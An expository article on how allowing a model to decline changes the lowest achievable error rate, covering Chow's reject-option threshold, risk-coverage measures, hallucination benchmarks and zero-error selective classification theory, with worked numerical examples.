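# Forced answering and permitted abstention: how the option to decline changes the lowest error rate a model can reach

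## What forced answering means and how errors are counted when a model may decline

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and people then ask it questions in ordinary language. Many of its answers are right, but some are false and read just as smoothly. These are usually called hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible but false statements that a language model generates.

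Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) open *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind that announcement, with an example. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai was born in autumn.

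The prompt also allowed the model to output "I don't know". An explicit output that declines to answer is called an abstention, or a rejection in older work on pattern recognition. In forced answering, the model does not have this option and must give a definite answer to every question.

The distinction matters for interpreting several theorems, proved since 2023, which state that language models must produce falsehoods at some minimum rate. Such a minimum is an error floor, the lowest error rate that any model can reach under stated assumptions. For example, suppose that the training text reveals nothing about the birthdays of a large group of people, and that all 365 dates are equally likely. A guess is then right once in 365 times, and no larger network or better training method can improve on that. Under forced answering, the floor for these questions is 364 errors in 365, or about 99.7%.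 If the model may decline, the floor is zero because it can decline every question, even though it still knows none of the birthdays. So for any proven floor, it makes sense to ask how much of it comes from missing knowledge and how much from an assumption that the model must answer.

Many of these theorems concern base models. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they produce a base model by fitting it to a large collection of text, so that it gives high probability to the sort of thing people write. In the second, post-training, they adjust the model further, often to reduce hallucinations. A base model is trained to imitate text, which is different from answering questions correctly, and a theorem about base models may not apply to the chatbot that people use.

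### What counts as declining

The convention throughout this literature is that an abstention is not an error. Kalai and colleagues, for instance, divide all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, and count "I don't know" as valid. A model that declines to name the capital of France has failed its user, but it has not told the user anything false, so it makes sense to record that failure separately, as a question left unanswered.

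Someone has to decide which outputs count as abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 factual questions, built by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which a second language model sorts each response into one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The response "24.8" is correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but less precise than the question requires. A response such as "I'm not certain without checking a reliable source" is classed as not attempted, as is a request for more context.

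Some responses fall between an answer and an abstention. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true reply about Kalai's birthday, though it is not a date. "I would guess the third of July" gives a date but expresses doubt about it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, concede that their split into correct, incorrect and abstaining responses is deliberately simple and leaves out such hedged language. The theory mostly leaves it out too, as do the examples below.

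### One hundred questions

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions, each with one right answer. It is certain to answer 60 of them correctly. On another 20, it has narrowed the answer to two equally likely candidates, so a guess is right half the time. On the last 20, its best guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right. Suppose also that the model can tell these groups apart, which real models do only imperfectly.

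Under forced answering, the model makes on average 10 errors on the two-way questions and 18 on the long shots, 28 in all. If it can decline and does so on the 20 long shots, it gives 80 answers, of which 10 are wrong on average. If it also declines the two-way questions, it gives 60 answers and makes no errors.

Coverage is the share of questions that receive a definite answer, so these three policies have coverage of 100%, 80% and 60%. Errors disappear as coverage falls, but so do some correct answers. By declining all 40 doubtful questions, the model gives up 12 that it would have guessed right, ten from the two-way group and two from the long shots. The value of this trade depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, which the numbers so far don't measure.

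The number of expected errors also depends on which questions the model declines. Suppose it declined the 20 two-way questions and answered the long shots. Coverage would again be 80%, but expected errors would rise from 10 to 18.

The model could go further and decline all 100 questions. It would then make no errors, and declining everything would give the same result on any other test. El-Yaniv and Wiener, who formalized the trade-off between coverage and error in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), call zero error trivial to achieve in this way. Kalai and colleagues describe a less extreme version, a system made of a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is of little use to somebody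 whose question is not in the database.

So an error floor for a model that may decline is meaningful only if the model must also reach some minimum coverage. Without that requirement, the floor is always zero. On the 100-question test, the floor is also zero if the model must answer 60 questions or fewer. Answers 61 to 80 have to come from the two-way questions, and each adds half an expected error. Each answer after that adds nine-tenths of an error. The lowest expected number of errors is therefore 5 for 70 answers, 10 for 80, 19 for 90 and 28 for all 100.

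*AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) poses the problem in two ways: set a minimum coverage and minimize the error rate among the answers given, or set a maximum error rate among those answers and maximize coverage. In the example, if a user accepts at most 5% wrong answers, the model can answer 66 questions, with 3 expected errors. Answering a 67th would raise the expected error rate to 5.2%.

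These floors depend on what one hypothetical model knows, and a model that had learned more would do better. A floor for every model requires a limit that applies to all of them. In the birthday case, that limit was information missing from the training text.

### Three denominators

When a model may decline to answer, "error rate" has more than one definition. The numerator is always the number of wrong answers, but the denominator varies.

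The overall error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions, including abstentions, which don't count as errors. The selective risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions answered. When the model declines the long shots in the example, the overall error rate is 10% (10 wrong out of 100) and the selective risk is 12.5% (10 wrong out of 80). The overall error rate always equals the selective risk times the coverage, and the two rates are equal under forced answering.

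Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, explain when to quote each number. They discuss classifiers that can reject a case, with medical diagnosis as one example. A patient whose case the system has accepted wants to know how often accepted cases turn out wrong, which is the selective risk. Someone judging the whole system wants to know how likely any incoming case is to end in an undetected mistake, with rejected cases included in the total. Traub and colleagues call this the "generalized risk", and it equals the overall error rate when every mistake counts equally. A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. For the 100 questions, the selective risk is zero up to 60% coverage, then rises to 12.5% at 80% coverage and 28% at full coverage.

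A third measure divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model got wrong, got partly right or declined. Jackson and colleagues call this the "hallucination rate". Its aim is sensible: to measure how often a model without the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. The table applies all three measures to the invented test.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Overall error rate | Selective risk | Wrong ÷ all not correct |
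|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 72 | 28 | 0 | 28% | 28% | 100% |
| Decline the long shots | 70 | 10 | 20 | 10% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Decline the two-way questions only | 62 | 18 | 20 | 18% | 22.5% | 47.4% |
| Decline both groups | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | undefined | 0% |

The last column is odd in two ways. Under forced answering it is 100% for any model that makes at least one mistake, however much the model knows (leaving partly correct answers aside). It can also get worse as a model improves. Suppose further training teaches the model that declines the long shots the answers to 15 of those 20 questions. It now has 85 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 5 abstentions. The overall error rate is still 10% and the selective risk has fallen to 10.5%, but the figure in the last column has doubled from 33.3% to 66.7%, because the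 same ten errors are now divided by 15 questions not answered correctly instead of 30.

The gaps are just as wide for real models. Kalai and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the remaining 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined only 2.6%. The overall error rate of o4-mini is nearly four times that of GPT-5-mini, but their selective risks are much closer, at 78.9% and 56.5%. Most of the newer model's advantage came from declining, and when it answered, it was still wrong more often than right. On the third measure, GPT-5-mini scores 24.8% and o4-mini 96.7%.

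The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. OpenAI had earlier published SimpleQA figures for what appears to be the same newer model, under the name gpt-5-thinking-mini, which answered 22% of questions correctly, answered 26% incorrectly and declined 52%. The 2026 run has a lower overall error rate than the earlier one (20.8% against 26%) but a slightly higher selective risk (56.5% against about 54%).

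The "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it does not get right, but a reader may well take it for the share of the model's answers that are false. Jackson and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the better rates in their 2025 results. The 26% applies to the 84% of questions it did not get right, so the model answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Leaving aside partly correct answers, roughly 58% of its definite answers were wrong.

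Different models also lead on accuracy and on the third measure, the hallucination rate. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version in autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of zero, lower than either model's. The benchmark's main score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a program would have come fourth on this score among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

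### Where the pressure to answer sits

A forcing condition is an assumption in a theorem, or a rule in a test, that makes a model answer when it would do better to decline. The allowed outputs can force an answer, as when a multiple-choice question has four options and no "I don't know". So can a coverage requirement, as in standard learning theory, which requires a label for every input. Another forcing condition is a requirement to match the training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that models which predict text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would predict ordinary text very badly. Scoring can also be a forcing condition. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, the model may decline but can never gain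 by doing so.

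## 1957–1970: the best rule for declining when the probabilities are known

In the birthday example, the floor under forced answering comes from facts missing from the training text. A floor can also come from ambiguous evidence. Suppose a machine reads printed digits, and one smudged mark is a 3 in 70% of cases and an 8 in the other 30%. If the machine must name a digit, its best choice is always 3, which is wrong 30% of the time. Knowing the exact percentages doesn't lower that error rate, because both digits leave the same mark.

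In general, if x is the evidence and m(x), or just m, is the probability of the most probable answer given x, then the best guess is wrong with probability 1 − m(x). The average of this probability over all the evidence that comes in is the Bayes error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) defines the Bayes error as the lowest error probability that a classifier can reach when it assigns every case to a class. The birthday example fits the same formula if x includes the training text as well as the question.

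### From costs to a threshold

C. K. Chow, a researcher at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out which cases to reject in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957). Agrawala (1977) reprints the paper and Chow's 1970 sequel in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. According to the lecture slides *Classification Reliability and Reject Option*, the 1957 paper was the first attempt to give rejection a sound formal theory. Chow had in mind a machine that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as checks. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, but worn printing and noise in the device distorted the signal.

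The rule follows from comparing costs. Let an error cost Cₑ and a rejection cost Cᵣ, which is smaller, and let a correct answer cost nothing. If the machine gives an answer that has probability p of being right, its expected cost is (1 − p)Cₑ. The most probable answer therefore has the lowest expected cost, (1 − m)Cₑ. Declining costs Cᵣ whatever the truth is. So answering is cheaper when (1 − m)Cₑ is less than Cᵣ, which is the same as

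m > 1 − Cᵣ/Cₑ.

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold t. The machine gives the most probable answer if its probability is above t and declines if it is below. At exactly t, the two actions have the same expected loss. Since the machine decides each case separately, choosing the action with the lower expected loss in each case also minimizes the average loss.

Suppose a misread digit costs a bank $10 on average, and having a clerk check a rejected one costs $1. Then t = 0.9, and the machine should reject the smudged mark, for which m is only 0.7. If the clerk's time cost $4, t would be 0.6 and the machine should read the mark as a 3. With only two candidate answers, m is never below 1/2, so if a rejection costs at least half as much as an error, it is never worth making, and the rule amounts to forced answering. Penalties for wrong answers in language-model tests set a threshold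 by the same arithmetic.

Chow's 1957 treatment is more general, since it lets each confusion have its own loss. Reading a four as an asterisk, for instance, may do less damage than reading it as a nine. The machine calculates the expected loss of each possible output, including rejection, and chooses the output with the lowest, which may not be the most probable character. The rule reduces to a single threshold when the loss is the same for every error, the same for every rejection and the same for every correct answer.

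Costs can be hard to state, so Chow also proved a result that doesn't require them. Among all rules that reject a given share of cases, none has a lower error rate than the threshold rule. Any other rule with the same rejection rate can be changed to give the most probable answer whenever it answers, which cannot increase its errors. The two rules then differ only in which cases they reject. The cases that only the threshold rule rejects have m of at most t, and those that only the other rule rejects have m of at least t. These two groups have the same total probability because the rejection rates are equal. The answers that only the other rule gives are therefore no more likely to be right than those that only the threshold rule gives, so the other rule makes at least as many errors.

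The same paper describes a machine that never errs. If the noise is bounded, some signals can come from only one character. The machine answers those signals and rejects all others, so its coverage equals the probability of receiving an unambiguous signal. Without such signals, it would have to reject everything to avoid errors.

### Computing errors from rejections

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow, by then at IBM, showed that the rejection rate alone is enough to work out the error rate. Let R(t) be the share of cases that the machine rejects at confidence threshold t. (Chow's own threshold is one minus this t, so the formulas look different in the original.)

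Suppose an operator lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.89, and the rejection rate falls from 30% to 28%. The 2% of cases that the machine now accepts all have m between 0.89 and 0.90, so between 10% and 11% of them will be wrong. They add 0.20 to 0.22 percentage points to the overall error rate. Now start at a threshold of 1, where the machine answers only when it is certain, and lower the threshold to t in very small steps, adding up the errors that each step lets in. The total is

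E(t) = ∫ (1 − u) dR(u), with u running from t to 1,

where E(t) is the overall error rate. The formula doesn't depend on the shape of the underlying distributions. It needs only the rejection rate at each threshold from t upward, and it needs the probabilities behind those rejections to be correct.

Engineers can use the relation to estimate the error rate from the rejection rate without checking any answers. Chow saw this as its practical advantage, because finding recognition errors usually takes human inspection, whereas a machine can count its own rejections. Chow also suggested using the relation to check a design. Engineers typically assumed some form for the noise and built the machine around it. If the measured error and rejection rates did not fit the curve implied by those assumptions, the assumptions needed revising.

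The relation also shows how many correct answers are lost for each further error removed. If the operator raises the threshold slightly from t, each newly rejected case would have been wrong with probability 1 − t. At t = 0.9, the next 100 rejections remove about 10 errors and discard about 90 correct answers. With two candidate answers and a threshold just above 1/2, nearly one rejection in two removes an error. This fraction falls steadily as the threshold rises, so removing the last few errors discards the most correct answers per error.

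Every answer given at threshold t has at most a 1 − t chance of being wrong, so the selective risk is at most 1 − t. It is usually well below that, because most answers are more likely to be correct than the threshold requires.

### An example with evenly spread confidence

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the probability m of the more likely one is spread evenly between 1/2 and 1. The average of m is 0.75, so under forced answering a model that always picks the more likely answer errs 25% of the time. This is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any model with the same evidence can reach without declining.

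With a threshold t of 1/2 or more, the model answers the questions with m between t and 1. That interval covers 1 − t of a total length of 1/2, so coverage is 2(1 − t). The chance of error on the answered questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1 − t, so its average, the selective risk, is (1 − t)/2. Multiplying coverage by selective risk gives an overall error rate of (1 − t)². Chow's integral gives the same result, because the rejection rate, 2t − 1, grows by 2 for each unit of t, and the integral of 2(1 − u) from t to 1 is (1 − t)².

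| Threshold t | Coverage | Correct, of all questions | Overall error rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (forced answering) | 100% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 43.75% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 19% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 9.75% | 0.25% | 2.5% |

For every 100 questions, declining the least certain fifth removes 9 errors and 11 correct answers. Setting t = 0.9 removes 24 errors and 56 correct answers.

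If an error is ten times as bad as a rejection, 0.9 is the best threshold. Counting a rejection as one unit of loss, 100 questions then produce 10 units from the single error and 80 from the rejections, 90 in total. Forced answering would produce 250. Declining every question would produce 100, so the best possible rule reduces the loss by only 10% compared with a machine that never answers. The lowest error rate has fallen a long way, but the model has become nearly useless. A model with better evidence would make fewer errors and also decline fewer questions, which no choice of threshold can achieve.

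### Fixed cost, maximum risk or minimum coverage

Chow's rule starts from fixed costs, whereas the two versions of the problem in the previous section start from a maximum risk or a minimum coverage. In the evenly spread example, a maximum risk of 5%, a minimum coverage of 20% and a ten-to-one ratio of costs all give the same threshold, t = 0.9.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that one type of rule solves all three problems in general. The solution for fixed costs was already well known, and they worked out exactly which rules are optimal for the other two. The shared type of rule picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, which is the most probable answer if all errors count equally. It accepts that answer if its expected loss is below a threshold, rejects it if the loss is above, and accepts it with a fixed probability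 if the loss is exactly at the threshold.

The random choice matters when many questions are equally doubtful. The 100-question test in the previous section had 60 certain questions, 20 two-way guesses and 20 long shots. No threshold gives 70 answers on that test, because any threshold accepts either all of the two-way guesses or none. Accepting each two-way guess with probability 1/2 gives 70 answers on average. For a maximum risk of 5%, the right probability is 1/3, which gives 66⅔ answers and 3⅓ errors on average. With fixed costs, randomizing is unnecessary because answering and declining have the same expected cost at the threshold.

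A user who knows the ratio of costs can find the threshold without knowing anything about the questions. In the other two problems, the threshold depends on how confidence is distributed over the questions. Suppose the questions get harder, so that m is spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. A user with ten-to-one costs should decline everything. A user who accepts at most 5% wrong answers also gets no answers, because even the surest one has a 10% chance of being wrong. But a user who requires 20% coverage still gets it, and 14% of those answers are wrong instead of 5%. Of the three, only a coverage requirement forces answers from a model that may decline.

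A maximum risk, which limits the error rate across all the answers given, is also easily confused with a threshold, which applies to each answer. In the original example, a user who accepts a 5% error rate overall should accept individual answers with up to a 10% chance of being wrong, because the surer answers bring the average down to 5%. Requiring at least 95% confidence in each answer would cut coverage from 20% to 10%.

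Franc and colleagues also conclude that a model can build the optimal rule from any score that ranks questions from least to most risky, which they call a proper uncertainty score. The score doesn't have to be a probability if the user sets a maximum risk or a minimum coverage and can find the cutoff by trying the score on questions with known answers. A user who starts from costs and has no such questions needs the probability itself, because the score must be on the same scale as the cost ratio.

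### Bounds from the remaining uncertainty

Calculating the Bayes error exactly is often impractical. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, bounded it with a quantity from information theory. The equivocation, I, is the average uncertainty about the right answer that remains after seeing the evidence, measured in bits. If two answers have probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty is

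H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit when p = 1/2 and zero when one answer is certain.

Hellman and Raviv proved that the forced error rate is at most I/2. When two answers have probabilities p and 1 − p, the chance that the best guess is wrong is the smaller of the two, which never exceeds H(p)/2. Averaging over the evidence gives the bound for two answers, and they extended it to any number of answers by induction.

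For two answers and a rejection option, they replaced the factor 1/2 with (1 − t)/H(1 − t), which is about 0.21 at t = 0.9 and shrinks to zero as t approaches 1. They also showed that the rejection rate cannot exceed the forced error rate divided by 1 − t, because each rejected case would have had more than a 1 − t chance of error under forced answering. If a machine errs on 1% of cases when it must answer, it rejects at most 10% of all cases at t = 0.9.

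In the evenly spread example these bounds are loose. The equivocation is about 0.72 bits, so the bound on forced errors is 36%, while the true rate is 25%. At t = 0.9 the error bound is 15%, while the true rate is 1%, and the bound on rejections is 250%, which excludes no possible rate. The bounds are more informative when the evidence is strong. Hellman and Raviv considered a machine that gets repeated independent observations of the same object. Its forced error rate falls exponentially with the number of observations, and the bound on rejections implies that the rejection rate at any fixed threshold below 1 does too. Additional evidence therefore lowers errors while increasing coverage, whereas raising the threshold lowers errors by reducing coverage.

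### When the probabilities are estimates

Chow's rule requires the true value of m(x). In practice someone has to estimate it from examples, and Chow conceded in 1957 that realistic estimates of the noise are usually hard to get.

How much harm a wrong estimate does depends on how it is wrong. In the evenly spread example, suppose the model is overconfident and always reports a probability halfway between the true one and 1, so it reports 0.9 when the true probability is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, it now answers every question with a true m of 0.8 or more. Coverage rises from 20% to 40%, the overall error rate from 1% to 4%, and the selective risk from 5% to 10%. If an error is penalized ten times as heavily as declining, the total penalty for 100 questions is 100 units, the same as for declining all of them, so the overconfidence has removed the whole benefit of answering.

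It also spoils the calculation of errors from rejections. Applied to the reported probabilities, Chow's integral gives an overall error rate of 2%, half the true figure. Fukunaga and Kessell found a similar problem in *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions* (1972), another paper in Agrawala's collection. They studied normal distributions whose parameters had to be estimated from samples, and their error estimates based on the rejection rate came out too low. Performance depended on the number of samples relative to the number of measurements per case. Error rates estimated this way are therefore unreliable when a machine learns from few examples, even if the formula is correct.

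The regular overconfidence in this example is easy to repair because the questions are still ranked in the right order. A user with some labeled answers can notice the excess errors and raise the threshold on the reported scale to 0.95, which restores the original 20% coverage and 5% selective risk.

Mistakes in the reported probabilities are worse when they change the order of the cases. Suppose that a machine that reads digits answers 3 half the time and 8 the other half. When it answers 3, it reports a probability of 0.90 but is right only 70% of the time. When it answers 8, it reports 0.85 and is right 85% of the time. If the machine may answer only half of the cases and uses a single threshold, it will answer only the 3s, and 30% of its answers will be wrong. Answering only the 8s would lower the error rate to 15%, but no single threshold can achieve this, because any threshold low enough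 to accept the 8s also accepts the 3s.

Fumera and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each class. In the digit example, a threshold of 0.95 for the 3s and 0.80 for the 8s would reject the correct half. Their own example uses two overlapping bell curves. Where the curves overlap, the estimated probability is too high for one class and too low for the other, so a single threshold wrongly accepts some cases and wrongly rejects others. A higher threshold for the overestimated class and a lower one for the underestimated class recover the optimal decisions.

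Fumera and colleagues report a proof that for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's rule with the same probability estimates. Setting all the thresholds equal reproduces Chow's rule, so the best set can't be worse, but whether it is better depends on the errors in the estimates. To find the thresholds, they used a step-by-step search that starts with no rejections and repeatedly makes the threshold change that gains the most accuracy per additional rejection. They acknowledge that this search may miss the best set.

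They tried it on optical and radar remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in England. The task was to sort 10,944 pixels into five classes, such as sugar beets, potatoes and bare soil. They trained a small neural network and a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a pixel by its most similar training examples. Both were trained on 5,124 pixels and tested on the other 5,820. For rejection rates up to 20%, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy on the accepted pixels than a single one. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels that they used for the comparison. Five thresholds can fit chance patterns in a particular sample better than one can, so part of the advantage might disappear on new images.

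## 1988–2021: how much can be answered without error after a finite sample

A smudged digit stays ambiguous no matter how many examples a model has learned from, but more examples can reduce the model's ignorance. Suppose tax law determines whether each person counts as somebody's dependent. Every case then has one right answer, but a program that learns the rule from examples may not have seen enough of them to work out a new case.

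Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, used this tax example to introduce a stricter definition of learning. Under the usual definition, from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, a learning algorithm must with high probability produce a program that classifies nearly all cases correctly. Rivest and Sloan allowed the program a third output, "I don't know", and called a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces never gives a wrong "yes" or "no". An algorithm whose program always declines is also reliable, so they added a second requirement, usefulness. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program must decline at most a fraction ε of cases drawn from the same source as the examples, where the user chooses δ and ε.

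Their method needs a teacher who breaks the concept into simple parts, such as "is my child or my parent", and teaches them one at a time. For each part, the learner keeps a list of every simple formula that fits the examples so far. It uses a part only where all the formulas on its list give the same answer. That answer must be correct, because the true formula is always on the list. The formulas may give different answers for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter when the generations in between have all died, and the program then declines to answer. It can also identify the part that caused the disagreement, so the learner can ask the teacher for more examples of that part.

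### "Knows what it knows" learning

Rivest and Sloan guaranteed few abstentions only for cases from the same source as the examples. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops that condition. Questions arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. The learner either answers or outputs "I don't know", and after each "I don't know" it observes the correct answer, sometimes with noise. One inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The learner's performance is measured by how many times it declines.

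They had in mind programs that explore. In their example, a program repeatedly crosses a network of roads and wants the lowest-cost route. The cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features, but the program doesn't know the weights. On its first trip, it finds that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A road with features (0, 1, 1) must therefore cost 2, whatever the weights are, but the cost of (0, 0, 1) is still unknown. A program that guessed equal weights would fit the data perfectly. But it would estimate the cost of the best route as 14 instead of the true 12, so it would keep taking its first route, which costs 13. A program that marks the cost of (0, 0, 1) as unknown has a reason to try that road, and finds the lower-cost route.

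If the learner has a finite list H of hypotheses, one of which is true, it can answer whenever all the remaining hypotheses agree and decline otherwise. After each abstention it sees the correct answer, which rules out at least one hypothesis, so it declines at most |H| − 1 times. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar that has n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other customer is also there to prevent it. Each of the n(n − 1) possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker is a hypothesis. With 20 customers, the learner declines at most 379 times, whereas memorizing the outcome for each possible group could take more than a million abstentions.

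Ruling out all mistakes in this setting can require a very large number of abstentions. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only if certain unknown conditions, out of n, all hold. A learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. If no mistakes are allowed, the learner can need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. For 40 conditions, that is about a million abstentions, compared with at most 41 mistakes.

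### Answering only where all consistent hypotheses agree

El-Yaniv and Wiener returned to random questions and looked for the highest coverage possible without error. Their selective classifier combines a classifier f, which gives every question x one of two labels, with a selection function g, where g(x) is the probability of answering x instead of declining. Coverage is the average of g(x), and under forced answering g(x) is always 1.

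They assumed that the true rule belongs to a known class F of hypotheses, and that the learner gets m correctly labeled examples, drawn independently from the same distribution as the later questions. The hypotheses in F that label all m examples correctly form the version space. The agreement strategy, which El-Yaniv and Wiener call the consistent selective strategy, takes any f from the version space. It answers with f(x) where all hypotheses in the version space agree (g(x) = 1) and abstains everywhere else (g(x) = 0).

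Like Rivest and Sloan's program, this strategy never errs, because the true rule is in the version space and a unanimous answer is therefore also the true rule's answer. The guarantee applies to each question separately. An unlucky sample can reduce coverage but can't cause an error.

Any rule that guarantees zero error must decline wherever the agreement strategy does, so no such rule answers more questions. Suppose a rival rule answers a question x₀ on which two hypotheses in the version space, h₁ and h₂, disagree, and it gives h₁'s answer. Because h₂ fits the examples equally well, the learner could have received the same sample if h₂ were true. The rival's answer to x₀ would then be wrong, and its guarantee would fail if x₀ had a positive probability of coming up.

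The learner can apply the strategy without listing the version space. It adds the new question to its examples, first with one label and then with the other, and checks each time whether any hypothesis in F still fits. If both labels are possible, it declines. For linear classifiers, which divide the space of questions with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, fast algorithms can do each check by determining whether such a boundary can separate two sets of points.

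### A threshold on a line

Suppose the questions are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The right answer is "yes" above an unknown cutoff and "no" below it. The learner sees 99 random numbers with their answers. Every cutoff between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes" fits these examples, so the possible cutoffs give different answers only inside this gap.

The gap is 0.02 long on average, unless the cutoff is very close to 0 or 1. The chance that no example falls within a distance s above the cutoff is (1 − s)⁹⁹, and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives an average distance of 0.01 to the nearest example above. The average distance to the nearest example below is the same. If the learner declines to answer inside the gap, it makes no errors and has about 98% coverage.

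Under forced answering, a sensible learner places its cutoff in the middle of the gap and errs on the numbers between that point and the true cutoff. Since the true cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, the average distance is a quarter of the gap, so the error rate is about 0.5%. In 10,000 questions, declining the 200 that fall in the gap avoids about 50 errors and gives up about 150 correct answers.

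These are averages over samples. In about 4% of samples, the gap is longer than 0.05 and coverage falls below 95%. Coverage guarantees therefore hold only with probability 1 − δ, unlike the guarantee of zero error.

A learner that tolerates some errors can also answer part of the gap. If all cutoffs were equally likely beforehand, a number 30% of the way across the gap is a "yes" with probability 0.3, and confidence inside the gap is spread evenly between 1/2 and 1. Under Chow's rule with a confidence threshold of 0.9, the learner declines only the middle 80% of the gap. Coverage rises to about 98.4%, and the overall error rate is about 0.02%. Unlike the agreement strategy, this calculation requires a prior probability for each cutoff.

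The result also depends on the questions being random. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) point out in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that such cutoffs are a worst case when an adversary chooses the questions. With a million possible cutoffs, the adversary can start at one end and ask about each in turn, so that every "I don't know" rules out only one and the learner may have to decline 999,999 times.

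### From nearly full coverage to none

For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that the agreement strategy has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a coverage of at least

1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

If there are fewer possible questions than hypotheses, the number of questions replaces |F| in the bound. For the proof, take any set of hypotheses that disagree on more than a fraction ε of the questions. The whole set fits all m examples only if no example is one of those questions, since such an example would rule out at least one hypothesis. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). There are at most 2^|F| such sets, so the probability that at least one of them fits all the examples is at most 2^|F| e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

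The corresponding bound for forced answering, from David Haussler's work of 1988, is much smaller because it contains the logarithm of the number of hypotheses instead of the number itself. With probability at least 1 − δ, any hypothesis that fits the examples has an error rate of at most (ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/m. The table shows both guarantees for 10,000 examples and δ = 5%.

| Hypotheses | Error rate when answering everything, at most | Coverage with zero error, at least |
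|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 93.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.12% | 30.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | no guarantee |

As the class grows, the guarantee under forced answering hardly changes, while the one for zero error disappears. No better proof could remove this difference for every class. Suppose each hypothesis assigns "yes" to one question and "no" to all others. Until the learner sees the "yes", it could belong to any unseen question. A learner that always answers "no" is wrong on only one question, but a learner that must never be wrong has to decline every unseen question. Using this class, El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that for some distributions coverage is at most about 1 − |F|/(8m), with probability at least δ. For the first row of the table, no general guarantee could therefore exceed 99.9%.

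Other classes do far better than the bound. With a million possible cutoffs on a line, 99 random examples still give about 98% coverage, because the nearest example on each side of the true cutoff is enough to determine the whole version space. El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved a bound that uses this property. It shows that coverage is high if a small subset of the examples leaves the same version space as the full sample, provided that the regions of agreement are not too complicated in shape.

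With infinitely many hypotheses, zero error can require zero coverage. Their example uses straight lines in a plane. All the questions are points on two arcs that bulge toward each other, like ")(", and the true rule is a line that passes between the arcs. Because the arcs bulge, a new point between two examples on one arc sticks out beyond the straight segment that joins its neighbors. One line can therefore separate it from all the examples on its own arc and leave it on the same side as the other arc, while another line leaves it with its neighbors. Both lines fit all the examples, so the agreement strategy must decline. The same is true of every new point, however many examples the learner has, so coverage is exactly zero. No zero-error rule answers more than the agreement strategy, so none can answer anything here.

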